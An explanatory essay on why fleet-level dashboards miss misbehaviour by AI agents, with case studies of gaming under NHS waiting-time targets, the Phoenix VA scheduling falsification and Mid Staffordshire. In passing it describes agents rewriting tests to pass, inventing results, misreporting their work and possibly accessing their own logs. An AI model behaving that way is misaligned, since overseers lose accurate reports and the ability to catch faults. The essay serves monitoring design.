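# Why aggregate monitoring dashboards miss misbehaviour in fleets of AI agents

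## What a monitoring dashboard shows and what it leaves out

AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent reconciling a month of invoices may open the files, write and run a short program, look up a supplier, then report to the person who asked. Many organisations now run large numbers of agents, often copies of the same model. A fleet is all the agents that one organisation runs at the same time.

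Each run can leave a stored record called a transcript. A full transcript contains the agent's instructions, every tool call and its result, and the agent's outputs. Some operators also keep the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working towards an answer. Software companies have their own names for these pieces. *Agent view*, Amazon Web Services' documentation for one of its dashboards, uses "session" for roughly a whole conversation and "trace" for one cycle of request and response within it.

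Reading transcripts is the most direct way to learn what agents did, but few operators could read them all. A fleet of 10,000 agents that each do 50 tasks a day produces 500,000 transcripts daily. At five minutes per transcript, reading them all would take about 5,200 people working eight-hour days. Operators therefore rely on dashboards, which display summary figures about many agents. Dashboards are good at exposing a broken server or rapidly rising costs. They may or may not expose an agent that invents results or takes a forbidden shortcut, depending on how the figures are produced.

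### What the screens display

The products are very similar. Microsoft's *Monitor agent health and performance across your fleet*, written for customers of its agent platform Foundry, describes an overview screen with fleet health scores, an alert summary, a count of active agents, error rates and compliance figures. AWS counts sessions and traces and reports the error rate, delays, the share of requests refused for exceeding a rate limit, and token use (tokens are the units of text by which providers bill). Grafana Labs, which makes dashboard software, sorts its panels into activity, performance, tokens and cost, tools, and quality. The tools panels show how often agents call each tool, how long the calls take and how many fail.

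Most of these metrics come from web server monitoring, where counting slow or failed replies works well because those replies are the problem.

Dashboards for agents usually keep that technical meaning of success and failure. Oracle's *Monitor and Evaluate AI Agents* defines the error rate as the percentage of user sessions that ended in an error. OpsRamp's *Agent Observability* defines the success rate as the percentage of agent requests completed successfully, without specifying who or what decides that a request succeeded.

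Some products also grade content. An automated evaluator, often another AI model, passes or fails a response. Splunk, a maker of monitoring software, reports the percentage of evaluations passed for bias, hallucination (invented or false statements), relevance, sentiment and toxicity. All five concern what the agent wrote, not what it did with its tools. Microsoft also offers evaluators for the accuracy of tool calls and the completion of tasks, and one of its Azure dashboards shows safety violations alongside success rate, delay and cost per outcome. So some of these dashboards do show misbehaviour, if an evaluator or a security product has detected it.

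Operators can also look at the records behind the summary. In Splunk's product, selecting a chart brings up example traces, and Foundry lets operators move from fleet figures to one agent's logs. When errors jump, Grafana Labs advises opening the conversations that contain errors. This is sensible, but it gives nobody a reason to open a conversation in which the agent did something forbidden without causing an error. Splunk also restricts conversation details to users with a particular role, so some of the people who watch the figures cannot read the conversations behind them. Microsoft has added a chat assistant that summarises the dashboard, and its sample recommendations concern delays, token use and load.

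### How much operators can measure

Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff, of whom 83% worried about unintended consequences of AI agents. "Observability" means being able to work out what a system is doing from its records. Pogorelec's news report *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) gives more of the results. Sixty-two percent of respondents frequently used agents to work out why their systems had broken, and 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output. Eighty-five percent thought it important to detect when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could do so reliably. About half said their tools were not built to monitor AI. In 38% of cases, the organisation had not decided which team is responsible for a misbehaving agent.

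Splunk sells monitoring software and gains from finding that customers lack it. Respondents may nonetheless understate the problem, since someone who unknowingly misses invented answers has no reason to report one. The 58% is also a share of people, not a measure of recall, which is the share of real cases that a check catches. Measuring recall requires an independent way to find the cases the check missed.

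Surveys by two other vendors are consistent with this. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, which surveyed more than 1,300 professionals at the start of 2026, found that nearly 89% had observability for their agents but only 52% ran evaluations, so at least 37% monitored their agents without evaluating them. In a Dynatrace survey, 60% named technical performance as their main measure of an agent's success, and 44% still reviewed the messages between agents by hand.

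### Five ways a summary can mislead

A summary figure can hide a few bad units in an average, measure the wrong thing, or leave out some activity. It can also lead those being monitored to aim for a threshold, and it may rely on records they write themselves.

Averages can hide faults concentrated in a few agents. A fleet's success rate is a good measure for detecting a fault that affects every agent, such as a bad software update, but a poor one for detecting a fault in five agents out of 10,000. A problem that is visible in the individual records but disappears in the totals is called an aggregation blind spot. Splunk's dashboard shows the fleet totals above a table with a row for each agent, which helps if someone sorts the 10,000 rows by the right column.

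An indicator is a measured quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, so it can be calculated correctly and still mislead. Microsoft's documentation for the Microsoft 365 admin centre once defined the confusingly named "exception rate" as the percentage of sessions that completed without errors, "meaning the agent finished the intended task". But an agent can complete a session without errors after answering the wrong question or making up a number it failed to find. A later version of the documentation drops this figure and describes a count of agents with errors in their conversations, which is a more modest claim. The difference between an indicator and what it stands for also allows reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by a route its designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent that must make a failing test pass can rewrite the test instead of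 repairing the program, and a dashboard that counts passed tests records a success either way.

Thresholds add pressure to raise scores. Splunk's software flags an agent when fewer than 80% of its evaluations pass on a given measure. An agent that failed one evaluation in six would score 83% and not be flagged. If a development team has to answer for flags, the easiest way to reduce them is to lift agents from 79% to 81% and leave the agents at 40% for later. The indicator has then become a target, because it has a required level and missing that level has consequences. Gaming means improving an indicator without improving what it stands for, or while making it worse. This can happen without a plan, because developers who keep every change that raises the score and discard the rest will, over enough rounds, select for whatever raises the score.

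The next difficulty is that agents produce some of the evidence used to monitor them. Foundry's figures depend on agents logging their own diagnostic information in a standard format. In practice, the program around the model usually writes those logs, so the model cannot simply leave out a line. But the model does write its own reasoning and its closing account of what it did. An evaluator that judges a task by the closing account is relying on the agent's description of its own work. An agent with a command line and broad permissions may also be able to access the log files.

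Dashboards also leave out activity that never reaches the monitoring system. In Foundry, agents without a connection to Microsoft's logging service have no health figures, cost tracking or traces. AWS counts only agents that their developers have set up to send records, and bases many of its charts on a sample of those records. The Microsoft 365 overview includes unpublished draft agents only if they were made in Copilot Studio. The dashboard shows no gap where an unmonitored agent should be. Its runs are missing from both the successes and the total, so a success rate of 99% means that 99% of recorded runs succeeded. Cost reduces coverage further, because lowering the sampling rate is an obvious way to save money. According to Pogorelec, observability cost more than the infrastructure it monitored in 57% of the organisations in Splunk's survey, and half had received a surprise bill for monitoring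 data that year.

### A fleet of 10,000 agents

An invented but realistic example shows how much misbehaviour averaging can hide. In a fleet of 10,000 agents, each agent does 50 tasks a day and succeeds at 99% of them. Five of the agents then begin to misbehave on a fifth of their tasks, which is ten bad tasks each, or 50 of the fleet's 500,000 daily tasks. The table gives the expected figures for one day for each way of scoring the bad tasks.

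| Figure on the dashboard | Ordinary day | Bad tasks count as failures | Bad tasks count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures across the fleet | 5,000 | about 5,050 | about 5,000 |
| Fleet success rate | 99.00% | 98.99% | 99.00% |
| Failures by one of the five agents | 0.5 | about 10.4 | 0.4 |

The middle case is the favourable one because the scoring catches every bad task, but the success rate still moves by only 0.01 percentage points, which is less than it moves by chance. If tasks fail independently, the standard deviation of the daily failure count, the usual measure of its chance variation, is √(500,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 70 tasks, which equals 0.014 percentage points of the success rate. Real fleets vary more than this, since an outage or a batch of hard tasks makes many runs fail together. Over a month, the shift would become distinguishable from chance variation if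 nothing else changed, but operators change models, instructions and workloads all the time, and any of those changes can move the success rate by far more than 0.01 percentage points.

Sorting the same records by agent reveals the five immediately. An ordinary agent fails once every two days on average. The probability that it fails ten or more times in one day by chance is below one in ten billion, so even in a fleet of 10,000, chance almost certainly doesn't explain these five. Detecting a smaller excess would require longer records and would produce some false alerts.

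Sorting by agent works here because the misbehaviour is concentrated in a few agents. But copies of one model can share a tendency to misbehave, and the 50 bad tasks might then be spread across 50 different agents, one each. Sorting would not make those agents stand out, because about 3,950 of the 10,000 agents have at least one failure on an ordinary day.

The last column shows a worse case, in which the scoring recorded a success because the rewritten test passed or the made-up number looked plausible. The fleet figure does not change, and each of the five agents now averages slightly fewer failures than an honest one, because only its 40 honest tasks can fail. Someone has to review what the agents did to find them, since the scoring lost the information when it marked the tasks as successes, and no breakdown of the success figures can recover it.

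### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The five agents in the example are not responding to the dashboard. Two "laws" from the social sciences describe a further problem that arises when people or models do respond to a figure.

Goodhart's law comes from British monetary policy. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, worked on a study that found that the public's demand for money followed incomes and interest rates in a fairly stable way. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, though it held for a narrower one. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) attributed much of the breakdown to the new regime. Banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money back.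 Other developed countries had similar breakdowns, and the measure that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

Goodhart stated his law in a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) report in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that it originally held that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it for control. The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, dates from the 1990s. Manheim and Garrabrant add that people have stretched the law until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and that the name covers several distinct kinds of failure.

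Campbell's law arguably came first, with versions going back to 1969. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Both problems arose in some American police departments of the 1960s, where superiors judged police by the share of crimes solved. Officers could inflate that share by not recording complaints they were unlikely to solve. They could also distort the course of justice by helping a burglar get a lighter sentence in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed.

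Campbell's second claim is more serious for anyone running agents. An operator who chooses between versions of an agent by their success rates risks making those rates less informative and also selecting agents that cheat more.

Public services are a useful comparison because governments have for decades run hospitals, schools and police forces using summary figures that each cover many staff or sites. When the figures turned out to be wrong, inquiries, auditors and courts often went back to the individual records, so the figures can be compared with what was happening at the time.

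## Waiting-time targets in England and at the Phoenix veterans' hospital

From 2000 to 2005, the British government tried to shorten waits in England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) by publishing targets and penalising managers who missed them. It gave each NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. It rated acute hospitals first, in 2001, then added ambulance trusts in 2002 and the remaining types of trust in 2003. A rating combined about 50 kinds of targets and indicators, but a short list of "key targets", mostly about waiting times, largely decided which trusts failed.

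Hospitals had to cut the longest wait for a first planned admission to 18 months by March 2001, and by another three months each year until it reached nine months in March 2004. From March 2003, emergency departments had to deal with 90% of patients within four hours, rising to 98% from January 2005. Ambulances had to reach 75% of "category A" calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. An ambulance trust that managed less than 65% got no stars, however well it did everything else.

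Managers had good reason to care about their hospitals' ratings. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that the chief executives of six of the first twelve zero-rated hospitals lost their jobs. In 2004, the *Sun* newspaper gave two pages to the bosses of "Britain's worst hospitals". Nurses at one zero-rated hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. Trusts with three stars got public praise and more freedom from central control.

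Gwyn Bevan, a management scientist at the London School of Economics, and Christopher Hood, a professor of government at Oxford, called this regime "targets and terror". Bevan had helped to develop the ratings at the Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate whose visits later uncovered much of the gaming.

### What a target regime assumes

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, argue that governing by targets requires that the part of a service the government measures can represent the whole, and that gaming stays rare enough to ignore. They call taking the part for the whole "synecdoche", after the figure of speech in which "wheels" means a car.

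The assumption fits health care badly. A few indicators, such as waiting times, are fairly good measures of something people care about. Many more are imperfect. Death rates, for example, are higher at hospitals that treat sicker patients. For much of clinical quality there are no usable data at all. Bevan and Hood borrow an older comparison between dials, which give a reading, and tin openers, which only show where somebody should investigate. People who manage by targets treat tin openers as dials and assume that whatever they cannot measure will be acceptable. Under the star system, a three-star trust could contain a dreadful clinical service. One study found no relationship between hospitals' stars and the quality of their adult critical care, and the neglect at Mid Staffordshire later occurred in a hospital with acceptable ratings.

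Bevan and Hood take their three kinds of gaming from the history of Soviet industry, which ran on production targets for some 60 years.

Ratchet effects arise when planners base next year's target on this year's result. A manager who expects to stay in the job then has a reason to produce less than they could, so a sensible Soviet factory director would beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

Threshold effects arise when every unit has to reach the same level. Units below that level have to improve, while those above it can let their performance slip without penalty, so results cluster around it. A trust with excellent results and a few failures can even be judged worse than a mediocre one just above the required level.

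Output distortion means reaching the target by sacrificing something that nobody measures. In Soviet factories this was typically the quality of the goods.

Planners cannot easily design targets that avoid all of these problems. Basing each unit's target on its own past results weakens threshold effects but strengthens ratchet effects, and a uniform target does the opposite.

The amount of gaming depends on the staff as well as the rules. Some organisations report their own failures voluntarily, and others neither advertise nor hide them. A third group shares the government's aims but will manipulate the figures given a reason and an opportunity. Bevan and Hood worry that honest organisations will see this group being rewarded and learn to do the same.

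### Ambulances that arrived in just under eight minutes

The clearest evidence came from ambulance response times. The number of calls answered at each successive second should change fairly smoothly around the eight-minute limit, because nothing about a road journey changes at exactly that point. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement learned that staff at one service had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. The commission then reanalysed the data for every ambulance service in England and found signs of the same practice in around a third of trusts. Some had a small step in the distribution at eight minutes, some had a bulge, and one had a large spike.

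Bevan and Hamblin report a test that Hamblin ran on the cases where the counts dropped sharply at eight minutes. He fitted a line to the counts between 7:01 and 8:00, weighted by the number of calls, and used it to predict how many calls should fall between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the suspect cases, the actual number fell outside the range that should contain 95% of outcomes. The fit included any calls that staff had moved into the earlier minute, so the test may overstate the shortfall. But a spike that ends exactly at the limit is hard to explain innocently.

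Some odd patterns in the waiting times had causes other than cheating. One trust's data had a spike at every whole minute because its staff entered many of the times by hand and rounded them.

The headline percentage could not have revealed any of this, because a real response time of 7:59 and an 8:40 "corrected" to under eight minutes both count as successes. The evidence was in the trusts' call records, but someone had to plot the individual times to see it. Plotting individual evaluation scores would likewise reveal AI agents whose scores cluster just above the level at which a dashboard flags them.

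Other problems left no such trace in the recorded times. Trusts could decide which emergencies belonged in category A, and the share of calls they put there ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms chose a call's category according to whether an ambulance could reach it in time, though inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Trusts also allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. This would actually raise the percentage of calls reached in time, but people with emergencies in the countryside would wait longer for help.

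Ambulance staff continued to alter response times after the practice was exposed. In 2006, after whistleblowers at one trust contacted the NHS fraud service, an audit found that six of the 31 ambulance trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Auditors later found that control-room staff in Wiltshire had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The commission had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and the trust had changed its leadership at least twice since.

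### Emergency departments, waiting lists and an eye service

In 2004–05, emergency departments reported dealing with 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said this had happened to them. Two years earlier, 139 of 158 hospital trusts had officially reached 90%, while 69% of surveyed patients reported a visit of under four hours.

Fraud may not explain the whole gap of 19 percentage points. Patients may misremember how long they waited, or count from when they walked in rather than from when a clerk registered them. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government, also found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded the times, and some hospital computer systems were more than ten years old. But the survey answers at least came from people whose jobs did not depend on the reported waiting times.

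Doctors and inspectors also described tactics that hospitals used to meet the targets. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other people might need. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to move an emergency patient from a trolley to a bed, and inspectors found that trolleys in hallways had been reclassified as beds.

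In 2001, the NAO reported that nine trusts had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists for planned treatment, three of them for about three years or more, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The causes ranged from junior staff following a faulty procedure to what looked like deliberate manipulation. Four trusts found the problem themselves, and the other five cases came out only after outside pressure. In 2002, the Audit Commission, a separate public auditor, spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

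The worst documented harm occurred at an ophthalmology service in Bristol, where the reported figures may have been accurate. The service met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Clinical incident forms completed by staff showed that at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. A dashboard of new appointments would have shown steady improvement throughout that period.

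For these reasons, Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, argue that when a trust reports that it has met its targets, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four things has happened:

- The service performs as everyone would wish, in the areas that the government measures and in those that it does not.
- The measured services perform well at the expense of the unmeasured ones, as in Bristol.
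- The organisation has met the target in a way that defeats its purpose. Under a target for family doctors to offer appointments within two working days, many practices refused to book anything further ahead.
- The organisation has missed the target and hidden this, through ambiguous reporting or invented data.

All four produce the same figure, so a more precise figure does not help. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their targets. They warn that this range is not an estimate for the whole NHS, because nobody had audited the data systematically. The evidence came from scattered inquiries, and trusts supplied much of the data used to rate them. Bevan and Hood call this lack of systematic auditing the "audit hole" and suspect that it suited ministers, who could announce improvements without close scrutiny. They recommend less predictable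 assessments and an independent body to check performance data. Researchers elsewhere have tested this approach with random audits.

### Waits did fall

Even so, the improvements seem to have been real. At the end of March 1998, 67,000 people in England had waited more than 12 months for a first planned admission. By March 2005, the reported number was 24. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Reclassification and manipulated waiting lists could explain all of this only if they occurred on an enormous scale. After its last round of spot checks, at 55 trusts, the Audit Commission also concluded that the errors it found did not undermine the national trends.

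Comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom strengthens the case. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland had the same kind of health service but did not publish star ratings or threaten managers as England did. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had officially waited more than 12 months for planned admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Scotland's published statistics left out large numbers of waiting patients, so its true position was probably worse.

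Ambulances allow a closer comparison, because all four countries eventually adopted the eight-minute target. Three English trusts met it in the year before star ratings reached the ambulance services, and 26 of 31 did by 2004–05. Wales had the same target from 1999, missed it, and responded by lowering the required share of calls to 65% and then 60%, which it also missed. In 2005–06, Northern Ireland's service reached 51% of category A calls in time, and Scotland's fewer than 60%.

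Less serious ambulance calls serve as a control in the English data. No star-rating target required ambulances to reach them within eight minutes, and performance on them hardly changed. Better management in general should have improved performance on both serious and less serious calls.

Corrected times probably don't fully explain the English lead. Bevan and Hamblin report that corrections added at most six percentage points to a trust's result, while trusts had improved by up to 20 points since 1999. This is strong evidence that responses did get faster, although the six-point ceiling covers only altered times, not calls that moved between categories or clocks that started late. Auditors who analysed 471,000 calls found that English rules would have changed the number of category A calls in Wales by only 0.6%. The two countries' official definitions therefore seem similar, but English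 trusts may have applied theirs differently, since their category A shares varied widely. Faster responses also don't prove that more patients survived. Bevan and Hamblin suggest also recording how often crews restarted a patient's heart, partly because a trust would find it hard to explain faster responses with no more survivors.

The strongest defence of the four-hour target for emergency departments is Kelman and Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, which used data from all 155 English hospital trusts. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of any of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted.

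This is hard to fully reconcile with the accounts of cancelled operations and queuing ambulances. Perhaps the tactics were real but too rare or too brief to affect results across 155 trusts. Some of the evidence against hospitals was also weaker than it looked. A study of emergency departments found that departures peaked at the four-hour mark, though much less sharply than ambulance times did at eight minutes. But staff can hurry to discharge a patient who has waited three hours and 40 minutes, so a peak can appear even when the recorded times are accurate. Ambulance crews have far less control over exactly when they arrive. Bunching at a threshold is therefore a good reason to examine individual cases, but it proves little by itself about what happened in them.

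LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's research, concludes that targets with sanctions can work when they measure something important that people cannot easily manipulate. It gives ambulance response times as an example, but these seem easier to manipulate than it implies, given the corrections at a third of trusts. A fairer conclusion is that the targets improved the service but made the measurements less reliable. The government could see that waits had fallen, but not by how much, or what patients elsewhere had lost as a result.

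### What the Phoenix figures left out

Waiting-time measurements were distorted much more at the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wanted its hospitals and clinics to see patients within 14 days. In 2013, the Phoenix director made faster access to primary care the hospital's "Wildly Important Goal". Posters displayed each clinic's results, and part of the doctors' performance pay depended on those results. In her self-assessment for that year, the director wrote that the share of new patients seen within 14 days had risen from 32% to 50%. She received an $8,495 bonus and a pay rise, but the VA later withdrew both.

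The measure was weak because the scheduling system counted a new patient's wait from the day staff created an appointment or put the veteran on the official electronic wait list, rather than from the day the veteran asked for care. A request that nobody had entered therefore had no recorded waiting time.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) describes what happened to these requests. From about February 2013, enrolment staff stopped booking appointments and gave new veterans a helpline number instead. Helpline staff took down the caller's details, printed the screen and left the page at a printer in another office. Other staff collected the pages, though not every day, and about three people were assigned to add the names to the electronic list. Some schedulers kept printouts in their desks for weeks,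 and in April 2013 one had roughly 200. After entering a name, staff destroyed the page because it contained personal information, which also destroyed the evidence of when the veteran had called.

Appointment requests were lost in other places too. A computer-generated report listed about 1,800 newly enrolled veterans who had asked for an appointment but had neither received one nor been put on the electronic list. Nearly 1,700 of them had been on the report for more than 30 days. Supervisors said they had not known the report existed, although VA training material described it. Emergency doctors sent follow-up requests to a queue, which held 1,300 by December 2013. One man left the emergency department in September with a request for an appointment within a week. He died on 30 November, and the hospital called his family on 6 December to arrange the appointment.

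In April 2014, the electronic list contained about 1,400 veterans, and the inspectors found more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it. Because of a data-entry fault, the VA's national data showed fewer than 300 people on the Phoenix list, so headquarters could see only about 6% of the people waiting. Falsification explains only part of the undercount. Much of it came from a bad process with too few staff, which unintentionally made the figures look excellent.

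For established patients, the falsification was more direct. Their waits were measured from the patient's "desired date", which a scheduler typed in. Inspectors asked 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors about this date, and 30 said they based it on when an appointment was available. A scheduler would find an opening, ask whether the veteran could accept it, and record that day as the desired date, which made the wait zero days. Officially, 66% of established patients' primary care appointments in the 2013 financial year involved no wait. Eleven staff also said they had "fixed" appointments with waits of more than 14 days or had instructions to do so. Some did it by creating a new appointment on top of the old one, which reset the dates.

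### Warnings before the inspection

Hospital staff noticed that the reported figures did not match the waits they knew about. In June 2013, an administrative assistant asked why a wall chart showed an average wait of 36.8 days when a veteran he knew of had waited more than 60. The next month, an analyst objected to calling the programme a success while veterans waited at least six weeks for somebody to create their appointment. An internal ethics review recommended publishing the number of people on the electronic list alongside the good news. The hospital did not publish the number at the time, saying that some clinics were still setting up their lists.

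In an email in February 2014, the chief of primary care asked how half of new patients could be getting appointments within 14 days when more than 1,000 people were on the electronic list. Clinics were supposed to use that list only when they could not offer a new patient an appointment within 90 days. His best guess was that clerks were so slow to take people off the list that they booked only appointments in the near future. When the clerks became more efficient, the share seen within 14 days fell from 50% to 35%, so better service made the indicator worse. A month later, a doctor at another VA system asked how Phoenix had cut its waits so impressively, and the chief wondered to a colleague whether he could just answer "smoke and mirrors".

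Senior officials had warnings too. A national VA memorandum had described many of the same scheduling tricks in 2010, and regional reviews in 2012 and 2013 found that Phoenix was breaking the scheduling rules. The inspector general had issued 18 reports on scheduling problems across the VA since 2005. Complaints by whistleblowers, including Samuel Foote, a retired Phoenix doctor, and then a congressional hearing in April 2014 finally forced a full investigation.

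### Why 226 appointments were enough

For its interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), the VA Office of Inspector General drew a random sample of 226 first primary care appointments that new patients had completed in the 2013 financial year. Inspectors measured each wait from the earliest sign in the veteran's records that the veteran wanted care. They found that the 226 veterans had waited 115 days on average, and that about 84% had waited more than 14 days. The VA's own data had put the average at 24 days and the share waiting more than 14 days at 43%.

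Both averages describe the same 226 veterans, so sampling error cannot explain the 91-day difference between them. Most of the difference came from the time between a veteran's request and the day somebody created the appointment.

The final report compares the director's claims with estimates for all such appointments. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals, so intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in nine out of ten repeated samples.

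| Share of appointments | Director's claim | Inspectors' estimate | 90% range | Appointments checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, within 7 days of the desired date, June to August 2013 | 86% | 59% | 50–68% | 80 |
| New patients, within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% | 8–24% | 107 |
| New patients, within 14 days, 2013 financial year | 50% | 13% | 5–22% | 226 |

The director had presented the 50% as a result for the year, but it came from August alone.

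A sample of 226 appointments can be more accurate than records of all 12,341 that new patients completed that year, because the two are subject to different errors. The full dataset has no sampling error, but it is biased if staff enter the wrong start dates, and adding more records with the same fault doesn't reduce that bias. For August, the reported share was 50% and the inspectors' estimate was 16%, so the bias was about 34 percentage points.

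A random sample has sampling error, but anyone can calculate its approximate size. For a simple random sample of *n* appointments in which a share *p* met the goal, the 90% margin is about 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.16 and *n* = 107, that gives about six percentage points. The inspectors' margin was eight points, probably because they divided the appointments into groups and weighted them differently. Both margins are much smaller than the bias of 34 points. The size of the hospital barely affects the margin, so a similar sample would have been enough for a system ten times as large.

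The sample also had to be independent of the recorded waits. If the inspectors had drawn 226 rows from the scheduling system and averaged the recorded waits, they would have got about 24 days again. They succeeded because they chose cases at random and looked for evidence of the original request, which the schedulers had not entered to meet a target. Sampling AI agents' own success reports would fail in the same way as sampling the recorded waits.

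The inspectors acknowledged that at least a quarter of the sampled patients had received other care in the meantime, for example in the emergency department, so the 115-day wait for a primary care appointment did not always mean going that long without seeing a doctor. The waiting times also do not show how many patients the delays harmed. The inspectors reviewed the cases of 3,409 veterans and found 28 with clinically significant delays. Six of those patients had died, but the inspectors could not conclude that late care had caused the deaths.

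The VA's secretary, Eric Shinseki, resigned two days after the interim report, as HMP Global Learning Network reported, and his acting successor removed the 14-day target from employees' performance contracts. An audit by the VA's own health administration found that 13% of the scheduling staff it interviewed had been instructed to enter a date other than the one the veteran had asked for. It found at least one such case in 76% of facilities. The audit also concluded that the 14-day target had been unattainable with the doctors available.

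The sample included only completed appointments, so it could not contain anyone who was still waiting. The inspectors found those 3,500 veterans by going through printouts, neglected queues and unprocessed forms. Some of the paper came from a drawer in a clinic. They could not reconstruct everything, because staff had destroyed many of the printouts. Some audit controls in the hospital's scheduling software were also switched off, which made it harder for the inspectors to tell whether anyone had maliciously altered the data.

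## Mid Staffordshire hospital and its acceptable ratings

The waiting times reported at Phoenix were false. At Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, patients suffered serious neglect between about 2005 and 2009 while the hospital's ratings looked acceptable, partly because few of them measured what happened to patients. The hospital's operator, the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, even won foundation status, which gave successful trusts more independence.

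Robert Francis, a senior barrister, chaired two inquiries into the trust. The first reported in 2010 and dealt with the care itself. 966 members of the public and 82 current or former staff contacted it. The second, the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), examined why so many regulators and supervisors had missed the problem.

### What happened to patients

Witnesses described patients lying in soiled bedclothes for long periods, water left out of reach, and people who could not feed themselves going without help. The accident and emergency department had so few nurses that receptionists with no clinical training assessed patients as they arrived. According to the Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009), nurses in the emergency assessment unit had no training in reading the heart monitors beside some of the beds.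 The hospital had only one operating list at weekends, so a patient who broke a hip on a Friday might wait until Monday or Tuesday for surgery and go many hours without food or drink on each day of the wait.

The four-hour target for emergency departments made some of this worse. The hospital moved doctors from seriously ill patients to people with minor ailments who were about to exceed the limit. Staff also moved patients to a clinical decision unit to "stop the clock", although the unit had no staff to monitor them.

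The commission heard that heart attack patients received good care in the acute coronary unit, while the worst complaints concerned the emergency departments and medical wards 10, 11 and 12. This unevenness is common. An editorial by Mountford (2013) cites American research on death rates for six common diagnoses, which suggested that excellent and poor departments can exist in the same hospital.

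### Acceptable ratings and unhappy patients

The trust appeared largely compliant with the national standards of the Healthcare Commission, then the hospital regulator. The body that insured NHS trusts had rated its risk management. Local councillors and patient groups had found no systemic failings. The regional health authority, the Department of Health and Monitor, the regulator of foundation trusts, had examined its application for foundation status.

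Surveys were less favourable. In the commission's 2007 survey of inpatients, the trust was in the worst fifth of trusts on 39 of 62 questions, including whether patients felt staff treated them with respect and dignity. Staff survey results put it in the bottom tenth nationally for job satisfaction, quality of supervision and organisational climate. However, the study that compiled those staff results also put the trust in the top fifth for respect and dignity. The two patient figures may come from different years or questions, but a manager looking for a favourable result could have found one.

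Complaints from relatives were harder to overlook. Julie Bailey, whose mother had died in the hospital, led Cure the NHS, a group that campaigned for an inquiry. When the commission announced its investigation in March 2008, 103 patients and relatives contacted it, and 99 of them were critical of the hospital.

The commission acknowledged that nobody could estimate the share of badly treated patients from these letters, because people with a grievance are more likely to write in. But the letters described particular failures on particular wards, so investigators could tell where to look. They found the same failures when they watched staff at work, interviewed them and read case notes. Francis concluded that persistent complaints were the main reason the truth came out, and that death rates also played a part.

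Staff complaints were a weaker signal at Stafford because many staff feared the consequences of speaking up. The commission also found that the trust was poor at reporting serious incidents, so a low incident count would have been weak evidence that care was safe.

### How a hospital mortality ratio works

Brian Jarman, a doctor and professor at Imperial College London, developed the hospital standardised mortality ratio in the 1990s. It compares the number of patients who died with the number a statistical model predicts for patients like them. The company Dr Foster Intelligence published the ratios in an annual guide.

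The calculation begins with coders, who turn each patient's notes into diagnosis codes. The ratio covers 56 groups of diagnoses, which account for about 80% of hospital deaths. A model then estimates each patient's risk of dying from the diagnosis, age, other illnesses, deprivation, type of admission and a few other factors. Adding up these risks gives the expected deaths, and the ratio is

100 × observed deaths ÷ expected deaths.

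For example, a hospital might have 1,000 patients, 800 with a 2% risk of dying each and 200 with a 22% risk each. Its expected deaths are 800 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.22, or 60. If 75 patients die, the ratio is 75 / 60 × 100, or 125, compared with the national baseline of 100.

Coding determines the expected number of deaths. In the next table, the care and the actual number of deaths stay the same and only the codes change.

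| Coding of the 1,000 patients | Expected deaths | Ratio if 60 die |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60 | 100 |
| 50 high-risk patients coded as low-risk | 50 | 120 |
| 50 low-risk patients coded as high-risk | 70 | 86 |

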